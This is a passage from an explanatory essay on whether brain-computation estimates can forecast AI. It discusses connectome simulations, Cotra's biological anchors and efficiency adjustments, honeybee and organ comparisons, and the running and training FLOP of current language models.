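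- **Electrical fields:** suppose that a model calculates an average field for each small block of tissue and uses two FLOP per millisecond to apply it to each neuron. This costs 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, plus the cost of calculating the averages.
- **Glia:** the brain has about 85 billion cells that are not neurons. If a model spends 1,000 FLOP on each of them ten times a second, the cost is about 10^15 FLOP/s.

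These numbers are only illustrations, but each is at or below 10^15 FLOP/s. Adding all three would roughly double an estimate of 10^15 but hardly change an estimate of 10^17.

The arithmetic assumes that a model can summarise a chemical's effects without simulating the reactions that produce them. If the details of those reactions matter, as Cao suspects, the brain could take far more computation to model. Carlsmith reports an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where most people seemed to think that an adequate model would fall between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model of the chemicals in each cell, at 10^25. The range spans seven orders of magnitude even among people who attend such workshops, and they aren't a representative sample of neuroscientists.

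### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but decades later nobody could use it to predict everything the worm does. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour of its nervous system.

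A lack of computing power was not the obstacle. Even if each of the worm's neurons required as much computation as the seven-layer network, all 302 would need about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one V100 chip can do.

The map left out much of what a modeller needs. Images of a synapse show which cells it connects, but don't reliably show how strong it is or whether it excites or inhibits. They also don't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Many worm neurons vary their signals smoothly instead of firing all-or-nothing spikes, so a standard spiking model may not suit them. A map of synapses also omits signals that travel between neurons outside synapses.

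In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording from others in the worm's head, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring diagram. Some neurons affected others they weren't directly connected to. Tests on mutant worms showed that chemicals released outside synapses, probably neuropeptides, caused part of the difference, and some of these signals arrived in less than a second. The team's measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

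Since some neuropeptides act this fast, a model may have to update them more than ten times a second. At 1,000 updates a second, the computation required in the illustration above would rise from 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. This increase would matter to a forecaster who expects F to be 10^15, but the new total wouldn't exceed the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

More recent models reproduce some of the worm's behaviour. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a simulation of 136 of its neurons, fewer than half, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment. The virtual worm moved towards food in the same zigzag pattern as a real one. To achieve this, the researchers had to adjust the strength of the connections between neurons until the simulated activity resembled recorded activity.

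### Fly brains and larger simulations

A wiring diagram has been more useful for the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues describe a model of almost the whole adult brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They used the simplest kind of spiking neuron and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, they predicted which chemical it releases.

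When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also used it to identify a circuit that controls how flies clean their antennae. At about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, the cells in this model require only around 10^9 FLOP/s. But the model left out neuropeptides, the shapes of dendrites, direct electrical connections between cells and all learning. Its predictions mostly concern short chains of neurons from a sensation to a movement, where these omissions may matter least.

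In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system. They fixed the connections between 64 types of neuron according to the wiring diagram, then trained the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the model could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring and the training task were enough to make the model's T4 neurons prefer one direction of motion, as real ones do, even though the model left out the change in electrical resistance that real T4 neurons use to multiply signals.

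Work on the mouse tests more directly whether detail matters. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues built two models of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and the same connections. One model gave its neurons realistic dendrites, while the other treated each neuron as a single point. After tuning, the two models produced similar distributions of firing rates. This favours point-neuron models, which need less computation, but firing rates are a coarse measure, and neither model had to do any of the tasks that concern a forecaster.

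Larger simulations have shown mainly that computers can handle the scale. In 2024 researchers led by Jianfeng Feng described a simulation with up to 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, running on 14,012 graphics chips. It reproduced slow changes in blood oxygen that scanners record in people at rest, and it could respond to visual input. But it didn't reason or hold a conversation, and its wiring came from brain scans, which show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses.

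In 2025 Tadashi Yamazaki, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the supercomputer Fugaku. Their model had about 9 million neurons with realistic electrical properties and 26 billion synapses. It ran more slowly than a real brain and left out learning and neuromodulators. The researchers assembled its wiring from databases because nobody had mapped all the connections in a mouse's cortex.

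Simulations like these don't provide an estimate of F, because none of them can do the brain's tasks. The computation they use also depends on what their builders chose to include. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, suggest that artificial networks could replace detailed neurons in large simulations. The network imitating the rat neuron, for example, ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied.

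The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and running the model. Only running the model depends directly on the price of computation. Researchers had a map of the worm's nervous system and more than enough computing power for decades before they had recordings of its activity.

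### Could neuroscience find out which details matter?

More data may not settle the matter if researchers can't tell which parts of it are important. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip Carlsmith uses to illustrate levels of description. They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, so they could record everything it did without error. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

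In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the others affected only some of the games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong does a simple job, such as one step in an addition, that the other games happen not to need, so a researcher who concluded that it was specialised for Donkey Kong would be wrong.

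Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, measured average activity across regions of the chip, and searched for patterns shared by many transistors. They found plenty of structure, including some related to the chip's clock. But none of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into registers, which store numbers, and circuits that do arithmetic. An engineer would need to know this to build an equivalent that uses less computation.

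The damage experiment suggests a specific error in estimating F, although brains differ from microprocessors and methods that fail on one may work better on the other. A program can run the same games without simulating any transistors. But a researcher might reasonably decide from the experiment that a model has to simulate nearly half of them, because each of those stopped every game when it failed. Similarly, disabling NMDA receptors or glia can show that an animal needs them, but it can't show how much of their behaviour a machine would have to compute.

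## Whether a machine should cost what the brain costs

Suppose neuroscientists discovered which details matter and agreed on F. A forecaster would then know how much computation a model of the brain needs, but most AI developers aren't building models of the brain. The forecaster would still need premise 4, that a system built by other means will need about as much computation after an adjustment for efficiency. Multiple realizability doesn't support that premise, so it needs separate evidence. For evidence, forecasters have compared machines with organs and AI systems with animals, and they can now compare AI systems with people.

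### Cotra's efficiency adjustment

Cotra estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, plus or minus one, as quoted in a comment by David Schneider-Joseph that Scott Alexander reprinted on his blog in *Open Thread 422* (2026). On this estimate, AI needed about 300 times the brain's resources for the same work, with a range from 30 to 3,000 times.

However, Cotra assumed that running a human-level system would take only ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP/s, as Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A factor of 300 would have given 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At the rate of hardware progress Moravec assumed in 1974, the difference would delay a forecast by about seven years.

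A machine might not need more computation than the brain. Engineers can plan ahead, unlike evolution, so their designs might be more efficient. But many biological processes are still far beyond human technology, and Cotra gave this consideration more weight. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* quotes her view that a human-level system was unlikely to run on as little as 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. She didn't think other technologies gave any reason to expect AI designs to be that much more efficient than the brain. A person reads three or four words in one second, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

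### Kidneys, leaves and cameras

Some of the evidence from other technologies came from a short, informal set of comparisons by Paul Christiano. He concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as an organism to match its performance, and that they do even worse on manufacturing cost.

Christiano's calculation for kidneys shows how rough the method is. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. Kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's mass, so he guessed that they use about 0.5% of its energy, or half a watt. The machine therefore uses roughly 340 times as much. The table gives his summary figures.

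| Machine | Measure | Compared with nature, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its cost in energy | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its cost in energy | 2 worse |
| V100 chip | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 worse |
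| Camera sensor | Overall performance for its power | 3 to 4 worse |
| Moving machines | Energy used | 2 worse |

The two rows for solar panels differ by five orders of magnitude. Panels convert more of the sunlight that reaches them than leaves do. But at the prices Christiano used, a panel takes about 4,000 days to generate electricity worth as much as the panel cost, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. How far engineers lag behind evolution therefore depends on the measure, and we can't learn from leaves which measure corresponds to the efficiency of an AI system.

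Premise 4 requires the number of operations a machine needs to do a task, and none of these measures provides it. Christiano assumed that the V100 delivers 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain 10^15 on 20 watts, so the brain gets about 300 times as much computation from each watt. He then reduced the gap to a factor of between 10 and 100, partly because the chip calculates more precisely than the brain seems to need. This compares the energy each system uses per operation. It relies on the assumed 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and it doesn't show whether a program running on the chip would need more or fewer operations than the brain.

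Using far more energy than the brain might not delay AI much either. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At Christiano's price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $10 an hour, less than many people earn.

### AI systems and honeybees

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. She thought that AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the computer game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander objected that he had no idea what this meant, since bees and AlphaStar do such different things.

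Vision allows a fairer comparison, because bees and machines can both learn to sort pictures into categories. Cotra believed that vision models were about as capable as bees for a similar amount of computation. In 2021 Eleni Shor, a former Open Philanthropy intern, checked this against a 2004 experiment in which bees flew through a maze. Each bee saw a sample picture at the entrance and then had to choose which of four pictures was of the same kind, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

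To estimate the computation a bee used, Shor started from the number of neurons and synapses in its brain and Carlsmith's estimates of the FLOP/s needed to model each one:

1. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. At Carlsmith's rates, the whole brain performs about 10^10 FLOP/s.
2. About a third of the brain handles vision and learning, which leaves 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
3. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP per picture.

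A small neural network from 2019 used about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture, a thousandth as much. It chose correctly among five categories 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that bees would score about 55% on the same task.

This suggests that AI needs a thousandth of the brain's computation, whereas the comparisons with organs suggested 300 times as much. When Shor put her figure into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She recommended moving it only to about 2045, because she was very uncertain about her conclusions. The comparison also favours the network in several ways. Its designers built it only to classify pictures, while a bee also has to find flowers and fly home. The bees had learned only to match identical pictures, and worked out for themselves how to match by category. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI safety research,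 guessed that a fair comparison would reduce the network's advantage from 1,000 times to about 20 times.

The result also depends on which network we choose. The primary visual cortex takes up about 1% of the human brain's volume. If it does about as much computation as ResNet-152 does to classify ten pictures a second, at 10^10 FLOP each, then scaling up by volume gives about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Using CoAtNet-7, a later and more accurate network that needs about 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per picture, raises the estimate to 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Neither network is a good match for the primary visual cortex, which also processes motion and depth and relies on other regions to recognise objects.

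### Is there a constant gap between nature and engineering?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected human-level AI much sooner than Cotra did, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that we shouldn't expect two systems to achieve the same results just because they use the same amount of some resource. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year a computer first draws 20 watts. The computation that AI needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem, so a better idea can greatly reduce the hardware required. Brains also do many things in parallel that a faster machine might do one after another in fewer steps.

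Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The moon already travels through space, so he measures the moon and works out when shipyards will be able to build a ship that big.

Computation is a better guide than watts or the size of the moon, because AI systems tend to improve when they get more of it. Epoch AI notes that many successful designs in modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. This shows that performance rises with computation, but not that it reaches the human level at the amount the brain uses. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticisms don't apply if we treat the biological anchors report as setting bounds on the date. That defends a weaker conclusion and leaves premise 4 without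 support.

Cotra's adjustment assumes that the gap between evolved and engineered designs is similar in different fields, so that data on kidneys and leaves are evidence about AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, a contributor who had been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley defended biological anchors as better than the alternatives but called this assumption "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". The contributor found the evidence for it very thin and couldn't tell how to choose the measures. The contributor also didn't see why a forecaster should match the brain's size to a network's size, rather than the computation a brain uses while it learns to the computation that training uses.

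The same contributor sketched a theory that would make the assumption less strange. Evolution and engineering both search for good designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, their results might depend mainly on how thoroughly each has searched, and little on the field. The gap between their results would then be similar across fields at any given time. One test is whether the gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000, which would require different technologies to have improved at similar rates.

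Christiano's notes on history suggest that technologies have improved at very different speeds. He estimated that chips had become about ten times more energy-efficient every five years since 2000. Solar panels had become about a hundred times cheaper since the 1960s, which would have taken only ten years at the chips' rate. The comparison is loose, because one figure measures energy efficiency and the other measures price. But if technologies improve at such different speeds, a similar gap in 2020 would be partly a coincidence.

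Schneider-Joseph also objects that Cotra wanted to know how good the algorithms of 2020 were, but most of her reference points had little to do with algorithms. Comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, for example, would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander, who had followed the debate closely, hadn't heard the point before and asked his readers whether everyone had missed it.

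Another part of Cotra's model makes the objection more serious. She assumed that every two or three years, better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a system. Over 20 years, that cuts the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is about as large as the whole adjustment. If the algorithms of 2020 were 300 times worse than the brain, those of 2000 should have been at least 30,000 times worse, yet most of the reference points would have given nearly the same figure in both years. Chips are an exception because they improved greatly over the period, but that was progress in hardware, not algorithms.

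Comparisons with animals avoid this problem because they use real AI systems from a particular year. They deserve more weight than the comparisons with organs, even though the results of the animal comparisons conflict.

### Birds and planes

People often argue that AI will be difficult to build because the brain is extremely complex and efficient, and nobody fully understands it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in 2021 that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient and mysterious designs even when a simple and wasteful one would work almost as well. So the brain would look the same even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for human-level AI.

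His example was flight. Birds have feathers, light bones and wings that change shape, and they were still hard to understand when people began to build aeroplanes. Engineers did not have to copy these features. Once they had engines with enough power for their weight, they solved the other problems fairly quickly. Someone could have made a reasonable forecast by watching the progress of engines and ignoring the details of birds.

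This counters the claim that a different realizer must be as intricate as the original. It also shows that a natural system can help us predict when a very different machine will arrive, which Yudkowsky's examples might lead us to doubt. But the forecast works only if we choose the right quantity. An aeroplane needs far more power than a bird, but a similar amount per kilogram. In AI, nobody knows whether the corresponding quantity is FLOP/s, operations per task or computation used in training. Flight is also only one case, which we can choose now because we know the outcome.

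A larger set of cases would help. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed to collect them for 32 problems, from jumping to storing energy. For each problem, the researchers wanted to know how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and how efficient the first matching machine was. The project had no results at that point. AI Impacts later calculated that the Wright Flyer of 1903 could move one kilogram between 2 and 6 centimetres per joule, and the Wright Model B of 1910 between 3.6 and 12 centimetres. The ranges overlap, but they suggest that efficiency nearly doubled in seven years. An adjustment based on early aeroplanes would therefore have gone out of date quickly, and one based on early AI systems probably would too.

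### The running cost of current models

Forecasters no longer have to rely on bees and aeroplanes, because language models now do many tasks that only people could do in 2020. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, it uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In many models only some of the parameters are active for any one token. The running cost is therefore:

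FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Developers don't publish the sizes of the strongest models, but many publish the sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows the formula's results for three of these open-weight models at 50 to 100 tokens per second, a typical speed for one conversation.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
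| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4 × 10^13 to 8 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 4 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^12 |

If the strongest models of 2026 have 10^11 to 10^12 active parameters, they run at 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This is 5 to 100 times less than the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough for the brain's tasks, and 50 to 1,000 times less than the 10^16 that Cotra assumed. The formula omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which can add substantially to the total when the text is very long.

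These models also work much faster than people. Three or four words are about five tokens, so a model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, and a model with 10^12 active parameters uses about 10^13 FLOP. The lower figure is within the range that Cotra thought unlikely to be enough for a human-level system.

Whether she was wrong depends on what the models can do. They can already, in many cases, do Carlsmith's software task, which is to write code within an hour that solves a complex problem. But they are less reliable at longer work that requires judgment.

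So for the tasks that models do well, Cotra's penalty seems to have the wrong sign, since the machine probably needs less computation than a whole brain. As with the bees, this comparison favours the machine, because a programmer's brain also sees, controls the body and learns from the day's work. For the tasks that models still do badly, we can learn little from the computation that models use to run. They may need more computation, or they may need better training at the same size, so a model's failure at 10^14 FLOP/s doesn't show that 10^15 is necessary.

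### Long reasoning and many copies

FLOP/s can also be a misleading measure for systems that think for a long time before they answer. Suppose a model with 10^11 to 10^12 active parameters writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem. It uses 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs that much computation in 20 to 200 seconds. If a person would need an hour to solve the problem, their brain would use 18 to 180 times as much computation as the model.

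The advantage can disappear if the model is unreliable. If it needs a hundred attempts to produce one good answer, the total rises to between 2 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The person's brain performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in the hour, so the machine now uses between about half and five times as much computation. A person or a machine must also do further work to recognise the good answer.

Developers can also run many copies of a model together. A hundred copies use between 10^15 and 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, at least as much as Carlsmith's figure for a brain. We should compare one brain with the computation one copy uses if each copy does a separate job, but we have to count all hundred copies if only the whole team can do the job, because the team is then the realizer.

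A developer can therefore often reach the same performance with a large model that answers quickly, a smaller one that reasons for longer, or several that check one another's outputs. Each uses a different number of FLOP/s, so even for one task there may be no single rate of computation to compare with the brain's. But Carlsmith's tasks have deadlines, so a forecaster could still ask how much computation a system needs to finish in time, and at what price it would be worth using.

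## From the cost of running a system to the cost of training it

A forecaster who knew how much computation a human-level system needs to run would still have to work out how much it takes to train one. According to premise 5, the second amount follows from the first. Multiple realizability concerns what can carry out a function, not how anyone finds such a thing. We can know that glue catches mice, for example, without knowing how long it takes to invent glue. The thesis therefore doesn't support premise 5.

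In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) in six ways. She weighted each estimate by her probability that it was the right guide to the minimum computation required, and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that the true figure was higher than all six. All the estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Taken from biology | How it becomes a training total | Median FLOP | Weight |
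|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain's FLOP/s and the time a person takes to mature | Multiply the two, then adjust upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's FLOP/s | Apply a rule for how much data networks need, with tasks of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s, size of the genome, length of a generation | Apply the same rule to a network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
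| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's FLOP/s | Apply the rule with tasks of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, length of a generation | Apply the rule with tasks of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals since the first neurons | Use the total directly | 10^41 | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, although Cotra used the same estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain throughout. Even if neuroscientists determined that number exactly, nearly all of this range would remain.

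### A human lifetime

Cotra started from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, which she took as the time from birth to peak productivity. This was only about ten times what she estimated for training AlphaStar. To treat 10^24 as the training requirement, a forecaster has to assume that a machine can learn, as well as perform, at about the same cost as a person. Cotra doubted this. She raised the median by three orders of magnitude, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", for four reasons:

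- **Experience:** AI systems already needed far more of it than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play.
- **Size:** a larger model costs more for each second of experience and also needs more experience. Making a model ten times larger therefore raises its training cost almost a hundredfold.
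- **Manufacturing:** in Christiano's comparisons with nature, machines did worse on the cost of making them than on the energy they use. Cotra thought that training was more like manufacturing.
- **Innate knowledge:** babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and how objects move, which a machine would have to acquire.

These changes brought the median to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then argued that if a cheap training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have produced it already. She ruled out totals below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of totals between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved the median of the rest to about 10^28. Judgments about machines and markets had therefore raised the biological estimate of 10^24 by a factor of about 10,000.

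The point about innate knowledge is also an objection to the whole calculation, since a count that starts at birth leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. Cotra replied that developers might be able to build in the same knowledge by trial and error, or make up for it with some extra training. The genome limits how much evolution could have built in. It holds about 750 megabytes, and Cotra expected a transformative network to have 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, so genes can't specify each connection separately. But a short set of instructions can still be hard to find, because there are so many possible ones to search through.

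According to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky, who criticised Moravec for ignoring training, thought the right comparison lay somewhere between evolution and childhood. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. He may be right, but the range runs from 10^41 FLOP for evolution to 10^24 FLOP for childhood, which is too wide to produce a useful date.

### Neural networks and the length of a task

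Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three anchors that take the running cost from the brain and the cost of learning from experiments on artificial networks. After her adjustment for efficiency, the system performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. Judging by the networks of the time, she expected it to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her formula for the training cost is:

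training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of attempts

The horizon is roughly how long a system has to act before it is clear whether a change has improved its performance. The answer is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that plans a research project. Larger networks need more attempts to train. Cotra's central estimate was 1,700 × P^0.8 attempts for a network with P parameters, so a network ten times larger would need about six times as many.

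Cotra considered a system that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per second of experience and 3 × 10^9 parameters, which put the system between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Training it would take about 6 × 10^10 attempts of 3,600 seconds each, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. That would cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

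The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. The typical horizons for the three anchors are 32 seconds, nine hours and a year, each about 1,000 times longer than the one before. She argued for a long horizon on the grounds that a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so a training process might need equally long trials to improve it.

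But developers can sometimes divide a long task into short ones. Karnofsky's example is a model that learns to write a good next sentence, then repeats this until it has finished an essay. In Cotra's own example, a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra also considered a system that has to learn skills with horizons from one second to 32 years. Suppose a fixed share of its training goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if the share is 20%. We can't determine the right share from what is known about brains.

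These anchors require premise 4, because the estimate starts from the amount of computation the brain uses to run. They also require the rule about attempts to hold for networks more than 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, the largest language model that Cotra discusses. They don't require a machine to learn with the same amount of computation as a brain.

### The genome

For the genome anchor, Cotra still assumed that the network runs at 10^16 FLOP per second but gave it only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains. A forecaster who uses this anchor assumes researchers could search among equally compact designs. The estimate of how much computation the search takes still comes from artificial networks.

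Cotra doubted that researchers could find such a design quickly. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per second, while parameters in ordinary networks take part in one to 100 each time the network runs. She also tested the idea that genome size determines the cost of training on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the idea were right, a system that learned new video games like a person would cost less than $3 million to train, but researchers had already tried and failed to build one. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of a network's training has to involve long tasks.

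### Evolution

The evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. Cotra estimated it in three steps:

1. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. On average, about 10^21 of them were alive at any time.
3. The average animal performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, as much as a nematode worm.

Together the animals performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Most of this came from creatures like worms. The seven billion people alive when Cotra wrote performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, but for nearly all of the period there were no people.

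This anchor also depends on the assumption that engineers can search for a mind at least as efficiently as natural selection did. Cotra thought this very likely. Evolution maintained populations far larger than the search needed, and chance often determined which animals survived. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution, and evolution took far longer than a second to produce anything comparable.

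Critics object that the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their arguments. Jennifer Lin pointed out that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a wide range of possible brain designs and simulated bodies to connect the two. Estimates of the extra computation range from negligible to a total of 10^60 FLOP for simulating every molecule on Earth.

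If a simulation used as much computation on the environment as on the animals' brains, the total would only double. That would provide about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 10^4 FLOP/s for the body and surroundings of each of the 10^21 animals. Whether that is enough depends on which details of the world affected the evolution of intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress.

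Ahuja and Schmidt instead looked for a limit based on sunlight. Ege Erdil had calculated that the solar energy that reached the Earth could have powered 10^45 FLOP at the theoretical minimum energy per operation. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the efficiency of the human brain or body, which reduced the limit to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's total. They considered even this generous, because most natural processes probably turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do.

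Erdil also suggested that intelligence may have evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck, since we could only ask how long it takes on a planet where it did evolve. He thought that correcting for this could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. The evolution anchor is therefore not a strict upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution. But developers who train a model on text don't have to repeat evolution, since they don't need to simulate a world and the text records much of what people have learned about the real one.

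### Is learning from data intractable?

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that finding humanlike AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning the resources required grow too fast for any realistic computer. If they are right, premise 5 has a much worse problem than a wrong number, because humanlike AI might take little computation to run but be impossible to find, as Kalai suggested of programs that pass the Turing test.

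*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to van Rooij and colleagues, describes the problem they studied. A learner receives examples of situations paired with behaviour. It must use them to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses an acceptable behaviour more often than chance would. For example, if two out of ten possible behaviours are acceptable, the program has to be right more than 20% of the time. The required margin over chance can shrink as the situations become more complex, though not exponentially fast. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that any efficient method of doing this would also solve another problem that mathematicians know to be intractable.

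The reply objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the cases people meet. No efficient method can learn from every possible source of examples, because the patterns in some sources are as hard to detect as those in well-encrypted text. But human behaviour is one particular source, with many regularities, and some learning methods may suit it well. To repair the proof, someone would have to define humanlike behaviour precisely and show that it is as hard to learn as the worst cases.

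The objection is convincing, and the performance of language models supports it. The theorem sets a very low standard, and models that learned from examples now beat chance by a wide margin on many different human tasks. This suggests that human behaviour isn't one of the hard cases at the problem sizes that matter for forecasting, though it can't refute a theorem about how the required computation grows with problem size.

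### What current models have passed

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish how much computation they used in training, so Epoch AI estimates it from their hardware or from the models' test scores. When Epoch AI checked the test-score method against models whose training computation was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is especially speculative.

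| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of the 10^24 FLOP in a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models haven't necessarily used more. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In the discussion there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the larger Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

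Like PaLM before it, GPT-4 was trained with more than the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP and still couldn't do everything a person can. With a better learning method, 10^24 FLOP might be enough. The brain needs only that much, if Carlsmith's figure is right and we ignore evolution's contribution.

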